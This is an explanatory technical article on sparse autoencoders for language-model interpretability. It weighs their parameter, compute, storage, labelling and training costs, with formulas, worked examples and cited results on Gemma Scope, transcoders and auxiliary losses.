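# Do sparse autoencoders earn their cost? How to weigh what they add to a neural network against what they give

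## What a sparse autoencoder is and how it attaches to a model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns to represent another network's internal activity with a few active units out of many thousands. Its users hope each unit will stand for one recognisable thing, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs, part by part. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work on images in the early 2010s, where the units picked out edges. It became prominent in 2023, when *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from a team at the AI company Anthropic, applied it to language models.

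### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

The host model is the network being studied. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. In Pythia-70M, a small language model that Cunningham and colleagues examined, the list that passes from layer to layer has 512 entries.

Interpreting such a list one neuron at a time sometimes works, but it usually fails in language models. The method is to take one entry, collect the inputs on which it is large, and look for what they have in common. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small language model that becomes active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and one in an image classifier that becomes active on cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons like these, which respond to unrelated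 kinds of input, are called polysemantic.

A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. It assumes that a model represents a feature, or property of the input, as a direction in the space of activations. The stronger the property, the further the activation lies along that direction. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number that fit almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A model that uses these directions can represent more features than it has neurons, and each neuron then takes part in representing many features. However, when one feature is active, any feature with an overlapping direction looks slightly active too. This interference does little harm if features are rare, because overlapping ones are then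 seldom active together.

Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the effect as a kind of compression, in which frequent or important features tend to get cleaner directions and rare ones tend to share them. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to full-sized networks.

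### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If the hypothesis holds, an activation is a sum of a few feature directions, each multiplied by its strength. The task is to recover the directions and the strengths when all one has is the sums. Mathematicians know this problem as sparse dictionary learning, and an SAE attacks it in two steps. The encoder turns the activation x, a vector of n numbers, into a code z of m numbers:

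z = σ(Wx + b)

The decoder turns the code back into an approximation of the activation:

x̂ = Dz + c

W and D are matrices and b and c are vectors of offsets, all learned during training. In the simplest SAEs, σ is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each of the m units of the code is called a latent, and m is the dictionary width. Each latent has its own row in W, which determines when it becomes active, and its own column in D, which is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons.

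Training makes the following loss small, on average, over a large collection of activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values in the code, multiplied by λ. Without the penalty, a code wider than the activation could copy it, which would teach us nothing. The reconstruction error is needed because the penalty alone is smallest when the code is all zeros. Cunningham and colleagues also fix every decoder direction at length one, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without making the code sparser, by lengthening the directions and shrinking the values in the code.

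An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input by having fewer units than the input has numbers, whereas an SAE usually has far more units but keeps nearly all of them at zero for any given input. Peng and colleagues reason that a body of text may involve a great many concepts, but any one sentence involves very few. Bricken and colleagues chose not to use stronger dictionary learning algorithms, partly because they worried that these might find features in the activations that the host model itself cannot use. An SAE is built much like one of the host model's own layers, so its ability to recover features should be similar to the model's.

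### A worked example

Suppose a host model's activations have only two numbers, and the model represents four features as two pairs of opposite directions. French text points right, along (1, 0), and German text points left, along (−1, 0). Legal prose points up, along (0, 1), and recipes point down, along (0, −1). The SAE has four latents, one for each direction, with the same direction in the encoder and decoder. Every latent has an encoder offset of −0.5, there is no decoder offset, and λ = 0.1. A French recipe produces the activation (3, −2). A French newspaper article with a faint trace of legal prose produces (3, 0.4).

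| | French newspaper article | French recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Activation x | (3, 0.4) | (3, −2) |
| Scores Wx + b for French, German, legal, recipe | 2.5, −3.5, −0.1, −0.9 | 2.5, −3.5, −2.5, 1.5 |
| Code z after the ReLU | 2.5, 0, 0, 0 | 2.5, 0, 0, 1.5 |
| Reconstruction x̂ | (2.5, 0) | (2.5, −1.5) |
| Squared error | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| L1 penalty | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Loss | 0.66 | 0.90 |

One latent is active on the article and two on the recipe, so the L0, the average number of active latents per input, is 1.5. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction reproduces. To put errors on a common scale, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) divides the SAE's squared error by the error of always guessing the average activation. Explained variance is one minus that ratio. Here the average activation is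 (3, −0.8). Guessing it for both inputs gives a total squared error of 2.88, and the SAE's total is 0.91, so the explained variance is 1 − 0.91/2.88, or about 68%.

Interference is easy to produce in this model. A French–German phrasebook might have French at strength 3 and German at strength 2. Because the two directions are opposite, the activation is (1, 0), and the code has only 0.5 for French and 0 for German.

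### Latents, features and linear probes

The latents in the example match the features because the example defines them that way. Real training has no term that favors such a match. It favors accurate reconstruction with low total activity, which can lead to different latents. Suppose that most of the French text in the training data consists of recipes. Reconstructing (3, −2) exactly with separate French and recipe latents takes 3 + 2 = 5 units of activity, all of them penalized. A single latent of length one that points at (3, −2) needs only √13, or about 3.6. Training would tend towards a "French recipe" latent, whether or not the host model represents French recipes as a separate feature.

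A latent is a unit of the SAE, while a feature is a property that the host model is supposed to represent. A latent may match a feature, blend several, or match none. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) therefore distinguish the two terms in *Gemma Scope 2*, but much of the literature doesn't. Peng and colleagues, for instance, call the latent's activation a feature and the property a concept.

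Even as a name for the property, "feature" has no settled meaning. Elhage and colleagues tentatively defined it as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, find the word used for directions that an SAE returns, for components on which the model's later computation causally depends, and for true properties of the data. They complain that interpretability researchers switch between these meanings, and so treat an SAE direction that lines up with a property of the data as something the model computes with.

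A researcher who already knows which property to look for can use a much simpler tool, a linear probe, which is a classifier that works directly on the host model's activations. To build one for legal prose, the researcher labels texts as legal or not, then fits one weight per entry of the activation plus an offset, so that the weighted sum is high on legal texts and low on the rest. In the two-number model, that means fitting three numbers. The probe can find only the property in its labels. An SAE needs no labels, but its user must then interpret thousands of latents.

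### Other activation functions, and the transcoder

The worked example shows a weakness of the ReLU. The offset that sets the faint legal activation to zero also subtracts 0.5 from the French activation, which needed no correction. The L1 penalty also shrinks activations, because it increases with their size. Two later designs separate the choice of which latents are active from the estimate of how active they are.

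A TopK SAE, the kind that Gao and colleagues favour, keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero, which makes the L1 penalty unnecessary. With k = 1 and no offset, it keeps the French recipe's score for French at the full 3 and sets its score for recipe to zero. A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own threshold, sets scores below the threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. With thresholds of 0.5 and no offset, it reconstructs the recipe exactly, as (3, −2), and the newspaper article as (3, 0). McDougall and colleagues rely mainly on JumpReLU for Gemma Scope 2, Google's open collection of SAEs for its Gemma 3 language models.

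The same collection includes transcoders. A transcoder has an encoder and decoder like an SAE's, but it learns to predict the output of one of the host model's MLP sublayers (the blocks of neurons that alternate with attention) from that sublayer's input, using a sparse code. It therefore approximates a step of the model's computation rather than the model's activations at one point, as an SAE does.

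### Three ways to attach one

In the least invasive arrangement, researchers run text through a frozen host model, collect its activations and train the SAE on them. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes this procedure. Such an offline SAE receives copies of the activations and sends nothing back, so it cannot change the host model's output. It still needs parameters, computing time and storage. It can also mislead the people who rely on it, and the host model's behaviour will not reveal the problem.

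A spliced-in SAE replaces the activation x in a trained model with the reconstruction x̂, so the later layers have only x̂ to work from. In the worked example, they would receive (2.5, −1.5) instead of (3, −2) for the French recipe, and no trace of the legal content for the newspaper article. This can make the model's output worse, and Gao and colleagues test SAEs by measuring how much the substitution degrades the model's predictions.

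Researchers who want to edit single latents can avoid this damage by adding the error back. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses this method, giving the later layers the reconstruction plus the error e = x − x̂. The two add up to the original activation, so nothing changes until someone alters a latent. But the error can contain part of the signal that an edit is meant to remove. For the French recipe, e is (0.5, −0.5), so setting the recipe latent to zero gives the later layers (2.5, 0) + (0.5, −0.5) = (3, −0.5). A quarter of the recipe signal remains, carried by the error term.

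A built-in SAE is part of the host model from the start of training. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) apply a TopK step in all but the last two layers. The step keeps only 64 of a layer's 1,024 or 2,048 values, and those values themselves serve as the latents. Mack and colleagues insert a sparse bottleneck before every MLP sublayer and set its decoder directions with a fixed formula instead of training them.

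The argument for building an SAE into a model is that gaps in one added later are hard to interpret. Takahashi and colleagues point out that if an offline SAE has no latent for, say, the Golden Gate Bridge, nobody can tell whether the SAE missed the concept or the host model never represented it distinctly. When the SAE is a bottleneck inside the model, the sublayer after it can compute only with what passes through. But the SAE then also affects how the host model learns. Training may cost more, the finished model may be less capable, and the method doesn't help with a model that already exists.

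Bricken and colleagues also tried the built-in route but had given it up by October 2023, because a sparse network trained to predict tokens can still achieve a lower loss by giving one neuron several meanings. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and exactly one of four equally common features, A to D, is present at a time. Each feature calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise guesses among three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, even though the model has no superposition. A separately trained SAE minimises squared error instead, and Bricken and colleagues argue that this objective need not have the same problem. Experiments are needed to show whether the newer built-in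 designs avoid it.

People accept these costs in the hope that SAEs will describe what a model represents more compactly, learn the same latents in a second training run, detect known concepts, reveal unknown ones, give finer control over behaviour, and produce results that hold up on shifted or adversarial inputs. Cheaper methods aim at many of the same goals. McDougall and colleagues, who trained SAEs for every layer of five Gemma models, say that comprehensive suites remain costly compared with probes and steering vectors, which are directions added to an activation to push the output a chosen way. The question is therefore what SAEs provide that a probe, a steering vector or a reworded prompt would not have provided for less.

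## Added parameters, compute and storage

Nearly all of an SAE's parameters are in its two matrices. If the host model's activations have n numbers and the dictionary width is m, the encoder matrix has m × n entries and the decoder matrix has n × m, for a total of 2nm parameters. The offsets add m + n more, and the thresholds of a JumpReLU SAE add another m.

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides SAEs for all 26 layers of Google's open model Gemma-2-2B. An activation in this model has 2,304 numbers, so an SAE with 16,384 latents, the smallest width in the collection, has 2 × 2,304 × 16,384 parameters, or about 75.5 million. One such SAE per layer adds 1.96 billion parameters, compared with about 2.6 billion in the model itself. The count grows in proportion to the width, so SAEs with 65,536 latents per layer add 7.85 billion, about three times the model's own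 total.

| Dictionary width | 16,384 | 65,536 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in one SAE | 75.5 million | 302 million |
| Parameters in 26 SAEs | 1.96 billion | 7.85 billion |
| Compared with the host's parameters | 75% | 302% |
| Encoder operations per token, one SAE | 75.5 million | 302 million |
| Encoder operations per token, 26 SAEs | 1.96 billion | 7.85 billion |
| Compared with the host's forward pass | 38% | 151% |

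These totals cover one site per layer. Lieberum and colleagues used three: the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream, the list of numbers that passes from each layer to the next. Their main release, for Gemma-2-2B and two larger models, has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the versions with different L0.

### Running cost per token

The lower half of the table shows the number of arithmetic operations. Multiplying an activation by the encoder matrix takes one multiplication and one addition per entry, so the encoder needs 2nm operations per token. It has to compute a score for every latent to determine which are active. The decoder can use far fewer operations because it needs only the columns of the k active latents, which takes 2nk operations. With 100 active latents in Gemma-2-2B, that is about 0.46 million operations, under 1% of the encoder's 75.5 million.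 A program that multiplies by the whole decoder matrix, including the columns of inactive latents, nearly doubles the total number of operations.

The host model also uses each parameter about once per token, so its forward pass takes roughly 2 × 2.6 billion = 5.2 billion operations, not counting attention's comparisons with earlier tokens. A single SAE with 16,384 latents adds about 1.5% to this, and one on every layer adds 38%. At a width of 65,536, the 26 encoders need one and a half times as much arithmetic as the host model.

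How often an SAE runs depends on its placement. A spliced-in or built-in SAE runs on every token, while an offline SAE runs only on the text that someone wants to study. Reading an offline SAE's code also doesn't require the decoder.

Monitoring a single latent takes far less compute and storage than running the full SAE. In a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE, each latent's activity depends only on its own encoder row, offset and threshold, so a user can keep those and discard the rest. For Gemma-2-2B, that leaves 2,304 weights and about 4,600 operations per token, the same as for a linear probe. (This doesn't work for a TopK SAE, where whether a latent is active depends on the scores of all the others.) For detecting one known property, then, almost all the difference in resources between an SAE and a probe comes from obtaining them.

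Operation counts are only a rough guide to delay. *Beyond Dense States* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay for a sparse transcoder that a Llama model with a little over a billion parameters uses while solving maths problems. The model reasons in a series of internal steps instead of in writing, and at each step the transcoder turns the model's latest activation into its next input. Each activation has 2,048 numbers and the transcoder has 16 times as many latents, so the formula gives 2 × 2,048 × 32,768, or 134 million parameters. A direct linear path from input to output adds 4 million. With the offsets, the total matches the 138.45 million that the paper reports.

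Each step took 10.66 milliseconds, against 8.98 for CoLaR, a rival method that reasons in internal steps without a sparse code. Peak memory rose from 5.21 to 5.66 gigabytes. The transcoder accounted for 1.02 milliseconds, about a tenth of the step, which is close to its share of the parameters. Wang and colleagues timed one problem at a time. In that setting a GPU spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, so the number of parameters affects speed more than the number of operations does. These proportions could differ for large batches.

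Wang and colleagues report that their sparse model finishes in 140.5 milliseconds, 41% sooner than a version that writes out its reasoning, which takes 237.1. The sparse model is faster because it takes about half as many steps. CoLaR takes slightly fewer still, 12.70 steps of 8.98 milliseconds each, or about 114 milliseconds in total. The sparse model is therefore 23% slower than CoLaR at practically the same accuracy (40.2% against 40.1%; written reasoning reached 49.4%), but researchers can switch off its latents one at a time.

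### Collecting activations and training

Training an SAE requires activations from the host model, and producing them can take more compute than the training itself. By a common estimate, a training step takes three times the arithmetic of a forward pass, or about 0.45 billion operations per token for an SAE with 16,384 latents and a dense decoder. A full forward pass of Gemma-2-2B takes 5.2 billion, more than eleven times as many. Producing activations for a middle layer still takes more compute than training the SAE, even though the host model can stop halfway. For the widest SAEs, with about a million latents, training takes more compute than producing the activations, at 29 billion operations per token.

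Researchers who plan to train several SAEs on the same site therefore often store the activations. At four bytes per number, one activation from Gemma-2-2B occupies about 9 kilobytes. Lieberum and colleagues trained their narrowest SAEs on 4 billion tokens, whose activations would fill about 37 terabytes for a single site, while the finished SAE takes up 0.3 gigabytes. Even so, they calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again.

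Training one SAE takes a modest amount of compute. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, needed about 12 hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU, for each SAE they trained on 500 million tokens. Their SAEs for Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 latents. The total grows when researchers want SAEs for every layer, at several sites and with a range of settings to choose from. At the same rate, one SAE for each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers would take 312 GPU-hours, and Lieberum and colleagues used 8 to 32 times as many tokens per SAE. Their eight TPU chips processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds for an SAE with about 131,000 latents. At that speed, training one on 8 billion tokens takes about a day.

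Lieberum and colleagues put the total compute behind Gemma Scope at over 20% of the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), the announcement of the release, puts it at about 15% of the training compute of Gemma 2 9B, one of the host models. The two figures are consistent if Gemma 2 9B took at least a third more compute to train than GPT-3 (20 divided by 15 is 1.33), which is plausible because developers now train small models on far more text than GPT-3 received. The 15% figure leaves out the compute used to generate distillation labels, the outputs of a larger model from which Gemma 2 9B learned. Adding that compute to Gemma 2 9B's total would make the SAEs' share smaller.

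The project also filled about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of disk. For Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much, and trained over a trillion parameters. The five sizes of Gemma 3 it covers have about 44 billion parameters in total, so the interpretability tools are more than twenty times as large as the models. Researchers don't have to load all the tools at once. Because Google gives the weights away, those who study Gemma 3 pay only to run them, while anyone studying a model without such a collection has to pay for the training too.

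### Labelling the latents

Researchers usually have a language model label an SAE's latents, by showing it passages on which each one is active. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) gives the cost per latent as

cost = P_in × (T_prompt + T_latent) + P_out × T_out

where T_prompt, T_latent and T_out are the numbers of tokens in the instructions, the latent's examples and the answer, and P_in and P_out are the prices per input and output token. For an SAE on GPT-2 with about 25,000 latents, the total comes to about $65 with the small model GPT-4o-mini or $1,088 with GPT-4o, which is 0.3 or 4.4 cents per latent.

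EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated in July 2024 that it could interpret 1.5 million latents for $1,300 with Meta's open model Llama 3.1, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. Much of the difference comes from how labels are checked. The older check had a model predict the latent's activity on each token, which used about 24,000 input tokens for five passages. The newer check asked the model which whole passages activate the latent, which used fewer than 800.

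More careful labels cost more. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) proposes a label, tests it on new text and revises it, over four rounds. With GPT-4o-mini, this cost 0.6 cents per latent, 34 times as much as writing a label in one pass. The projected cost with frontier models is below 13 cents per latent. At these rates, labeling the roughly 30 million latents in Gemma Scope would cost about $5,000 in one pass, $180,000 using the agent with GPT-4o-mini, and up to $3.9 million using the agent with a frontier model.

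Many latents have no clear meaning, which raises the cost of finding an interpretable one. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports this cost for a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules. Having a language model judge 141 latents cost $28.76 and yielded 17 interpretable ones, at $1.69 each. Judging only the latents that are stable across separately trained SAEs would have cost $2.94, or 33 cents per interpretable latent, but this filter keeps only 9 of the 17 and needs at least one more SAE for comparison. Selecting latents by how closely they track particular protein building blocks works with a single SAE and would have found 14 interpretable ones by judging 25.

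A linear probe avoids this bill, although for some properties the labelled examples it needs are expensive.

### Why multi-layer versions cost more

A separate SAE or transcoder on each layer can't show that a latent in layer 5 and another in layer 6 belong to the same feature. Multi-layer designs address this by letting one latent write to several layers. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer and helps predict the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

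In a cross-layer transcoder for a model with L layers, a latent in the first layer needs L decoder directions, one in the second needs L − 1, and so on. That makes L(L + 1)/2 decoder matrices instead of L, so doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the decoder. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, so a cross-layer transcoder for it would need 26 encoder matrices and 351 decoder matrices. With 16,384 latents per layer, each matrix would have 37.7 million entries, for a total of 14.2 billion parameters. This is about seven times the total for 26 separate transcoders and more than five times the size of Gemma-2-2B.

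McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. They trained crosscoders for all five sizes, but on only four layers at a time. A crosscoder reconstructs the activations of several layers from one sparse code.

McDougall and colleagues reduced the arithmetic with sparse kernels, low-level routines that skip the latents at zero. The decoder then needs little arithmetic, and most of the rest is in the encoders. Each layer has only one encoder, so the total grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. Sparse kernels don't reduce the number of parameters, though, and the team still had to spread the decoder weights over many devices.

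McDougall and colleagues saved further time by starting from finished SAEs. They built their multi-layer models from the latents of single-layer ones and then continued training. Simply joining the single-layer models brought in near-duplicates from different layers, so each time they picked a latent, they excluded the most similar ones in later layers. They also trained the SAEs for the base versions of Gemma 3 further to produce SAEs for the chat versions.

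The near-duplicates suggest that using one SAE for all layers could save more parameters. For Gemma-2-2B at a width of 16,384, this would cut the parameters from 1.96 billion to 75.5 million. It would not reduce the compute needed to run the SAE on every layer, because each layer's activations would still have to pass through the encoder. The single dictionary would also have to hold the features of all 26 layers, so it might need to be wider, which would cancel part of the saving. The saving depends on how many features keep the same direction from layer to layer, which McDougall and colleagues list as an open problem.

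### Training on the same activations more than once

Storage needs fall sharply if an SAE can learn from the same activations repeatedly. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, tested whether it can, using a middle layer of Llama-3.1 8B. They fixed the total number of activations an SAE sees in training, N, and varied the number of distinct activations, U. The runs ranged from using every activation once to going through a small stored set 128 times. They repeated this for three values of N and four dictionary widths, with eight values of U each, for a total of 96 runs.

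Explained variance rose quickly with U, the number of different activations, and then levelled off. With 16,000 latents and N = 1.28 billion training activations in total, an SAE came within 0.005 of the best explained variance using 20 million different activations, each repeated 64 times. This cut storage from 9.54 tebibytes to about 153 gibibytes. Each doubling of the SAE's width roughly doubled the number of different activations needed, so at 128,000 latents storage fell eightfold.

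To describe the diminishing value of repetition, Koriagin and colleagues convert U and N into an effective number of activations:

N_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))], with R = N/U − 1

R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* sets how soon repeats stop helping. They then fit the explained variance as

EV = 0.760 − 0.328 m^(−0.486) − 0.440 N_eff^(−0.477), with R* = 103.3 m^(−0.526)

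where m is the width in thousands and N_eff is in millions. For example, take an SAE with 16,000 latents that goes through 1 million activations 128 times. R* is about 24, so N_eff is only about 25 million, although the SAE has seen 128 million activations. The formula predicts an explained variance of 0.580, which is also what Koriagin and colleagues measured. With 128,000 latents, R* falls to about 8.

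The saving in compute is smaller than the saving in storage, because the SAE still trains on all N activations. If C_gen is the cost of generating an activation and C_SAE the cost of training on it, reuse divides the compute by

N(C_gen + C_SAE) / (U × C_gen + N × C_SAE)

At the 5.2 and 0.45 billion operations worked out above for Gemma-2-2B, going through the data 64 times would reduce the compute about elevenfold. Koriagin and colleagues didn't measure running times, and each point in their grid is a single run.

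Explained variance, the main measure Koriagin and colleagues used, may also make reuse look safer than it is. Suppose a feature occurs on one token in 10 million. If tokens were independent, a set of 20 million would miss it about 14% of the time, and would otherwise usually contain just a few examples. Reusing the set can't supply a missing feature, yet explained variance would hardly change, since such a feature accounts for very little of the variation in the activations. None of the other checks they ran got sharply worse at the recommended sizes. But at widths of 32,000 and 64,000, the automated interpretability score came close to its best only at 160 million activations, two to four times the recommended number. Someone who wants an SAE mainly for its rare latents has reason to store more activations than the rule suggests.

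### The amortisation gap

The encoder needs little compute because it finds the code in one step. Older sparse coding methods adjust the code repeatedly for each activation until the reconstruction is accurate and few entries are large. An SAE instead learns one rule and applies it to every activation. Statisticians call this amortised inference, since the effort of learning the rule is spread over all later uses. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes SAEs as a fast, amortised approximation to sparse coding. The amortisation gap is the difference between the rule's codes and the best ones available.

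*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an encoder with one linear step and one nonlinearity always has an amortisation gap when features outnumber dimensions and two or more features can be active together. Such an encoder cannot recover every sparse code exactly, even where a slower method could.

To see why, suppose that three features, A, B and C, point in directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, and at most two are active at once. Every activation then lies along one of the directions or between two of them, and its position determines which features are active and how strongly. The encoder row for A must give direction A a score of 1 to report A correctly when it is alone, and must give directions B and C scores of 0 to stay correct when either is also active. But the three directions add up to zero,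 so any row's scores for them must also add up to zero, and these add up to 1. An offset can't fix this, because the error grows with the strength of the features.

O'Neill and colleagues compared an SAE with sparse coding and with an encoder that had an extra layer of neurons. They used artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions and 3 features active at a time, and scored each method by the correlation between the true codes and the ones it found. When the methods had to learn both the directions and the codes, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the SAE. The encoder with the extra layer did only slightly better than the SAE on the codes but about 10% better on the directions.

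The ranking changed on a real model. O'Neill and colleagues trained each kind of encoder on activations from GPT-2 Small, with 16,896 latents, and had GPT-4o write descriptions of 500 latents from each. They tested how well a second copy of GPT-4o could use a description to pick out the passages that activate the latent. The two-layer encoder had a median score of 0.83, while the SAE and sparse coding both scored around 0.6. Sparse coding also had the highest reconstruction error. O'Neill and colleagues suspect the cause was their implementation, which they had not optimised for this scale.

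They describe the gains as coming with minimal increases in compute, but that doesn't fit the GPT-2 experiment. Each activation there has 768 numbers, so an ordinary encoder has 768 × 16,896, or about 13 million, weights. The two-layer encoder has a middle layer of 8,448 neurons, which brings it to 149 million weights, more than the roughly 124 million parameters in GPT-2 Small. It needs over eleven times as much arithmetic per token as the ordinary encoder. Sparse coding with 100 adjustments per activation needs about 200 times as much as the ordinary encoder, since each adjustment involves two multiplications by the decoder matrix.

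The higher score also doesn't settle Bricken and colleagues' worry that a stronger method might find features the host model can't use. The test shows that GPT-4o can describe when a latent is active, which it could do even if the host model didn't use the feature. The only SAE in the comparison was a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, so the result doesn't show how large the gap is for TopK and JumpReLU designs.

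Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, link the one-step encoder to several familiar defects. These include dead latents, which almost never activate, and dense latents, which activate on a large share of inputs. In feature splitting, several narrow latents divide one property among them. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to activate on cases where a more specific latent activates instead. Making the code sparser typically worsened several of these defects at once. When Sun and colleagues replaced some or all of the one-step encoding with optimisation for each input, the defects became significantly milder. This optimisation gives up the encoder's main attraction, which is that it takes little compute to run, so they propose a compromise, LocA-SAE, which groups latents by the angles between them to avoid the full computation of solving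 every input separately.

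## Auxiliary losses, settings and training checks

The basic SAE loss has only one weight to choose, λ, but it causes several well-known faults. Most later designs correct one of these faults with an extra term or a different activation function, and each correction adds its own settings. Researchers usually find a good value for a setting by training several SAEs and comparing them, so tuning a new setting can take far more compute than the arithmetic it adds to the loss.

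### Controlling how many latents are active

The L1 penalty shrinks activations, as a simple case shows. Suppose one latent, with a direction of length one, has to reconstruct a feature of strength s. Its activation z minimises (s − z)² + λz, and setting the derivative to zero gives z = s − λ/2. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 3 gets an activation of 2.5, and a feature weaker than 0.5 gets zero. A larger λ makes the code sparser but shrinks activations more.

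Scaling the values back up afterwards doesn't fully solve the problem. In 2024, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the penalty also leads to worse encoder and decoder directions. Their Gated SAE computes a gate score g for each latent, which determines whether it is active, and a separate value for how active it is. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate scores. The on–off step passes no gradient back to the gate, so a third term trains the gate scores to reconstruct the activation by themselves:

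loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ ReLU(gᵢ) + ‖x − x̂_gate‖²

Here x̂_gate is the output of a frozen copy of the decoder given the positive gate scores. Running the decoder twice increases the compute per training update by 50%. To keep the comparison fair, Rajamanoharan and colleagues made the ordinary SAEs 50% wider. The Gated SAEs still needed only about half as many active latents for similar accuracy.

The user of a TopK SAE must choose k, and every token gets the same k whether it is simple or complex. BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary between tokens by keeping the kB highest scores across a batch of B tokens. After training, researchers usually replace that rule with fixed thresholds, so that a token's code doesn't depend on the rest of its batch.

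Raising k lowers a TopK SAE's reconstruction error but can make rare latents less reliable, which the error doesn't measure. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 at three widths and three values of k. In the widest SAEs, raising k from 32 to 128 cut the squared error from 1.35 to 0.89. But averaged over the three widths, the chance that a rare latent (one active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs) stayed active when the text was paraphrased fell from 64.5% to 49.7%. Quadrupling the width hardly changed this chance. With a large k, many scores lie close to the cutoff, so a small change in wording can push a latent below it.

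*AdaptiveK* tries to avoid the search for k. Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, train a linear probe to estimate how complex a text is and then set

k = k_min + (k_max − k_min) / (1 + e^(−s(u − 0.5)))

where u is the estimated complexity, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This replaces several training runs with one. It also replaces one setting with three (k_min, k_max and the steepness s) and requires a probe, which Yao and colleagues trained on texts that GPT-4.1-mini had scored.

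JumpReLU SAEs have to learn their thresholds, and their loss usually penalises the number of active latents directly:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × L0

A tiny change in a threshold normally changes nothing, because no score lies exactly on it, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Training instead uses an estimate based on the scores that fall within a narrow window around the threshold, whose width is the bandwidth, ε. If 4 of a batch's 4,096 scores for a latent fall in a window of width 0.001, then raising the threshold by 0.001 should turn the latent off on about 4 tokens. A narrower window often contains no scores, which makes the estimate noisy, while a wider one includes scores too far from the threshold to matter.

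With this loss, λ determines L0 only indirectly, so reaching a particular L0 takes trial and error. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues replaced the penalty with a quadratic one that has a target L*:

penalty = λ × (2/L*) × (L0 − L*)²

This penalty's slope is 4λ(L0 − L*)/L*. The slope is zero when L0 equals the target L*, and it matches the ordinary penalty's slope of λ when L0 is 25% too high. Below the target the slope is negative, so the penalty pushes the number of active latents up. A second penalty applies to latents that are active too often. With an aggressive version of it, no latent was active on more than 10% of tokens.

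### Dead latents

A latent that is never active contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the main loss gives it no gradient and it cannot recover. Gao and colleagues' remedy, often called AuxK, has the dead latents reconstruct whatever the active ones missed. Let e = x − x̂ be the SAE's error, and let ê be an approximation of e built from the k_aux dead latents with the highest scores. Then

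loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

The auxiliary loss adds three settings: its weight α, the number k_aux, and how many tokens a latent can stay inactive for before it counts as dead. Gao and colleagues typically used 1/32, 512 and 10 million.

Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, trained BatchTopK SAEs with 9,216 latents on 50 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B, with and without the dead-latent loss. Without it, 54% of the latents were dead at layer 7, 69% at layer 13 (leaving about 2,800 live) and 60% at layer 19. With the loss, practically none were dead.

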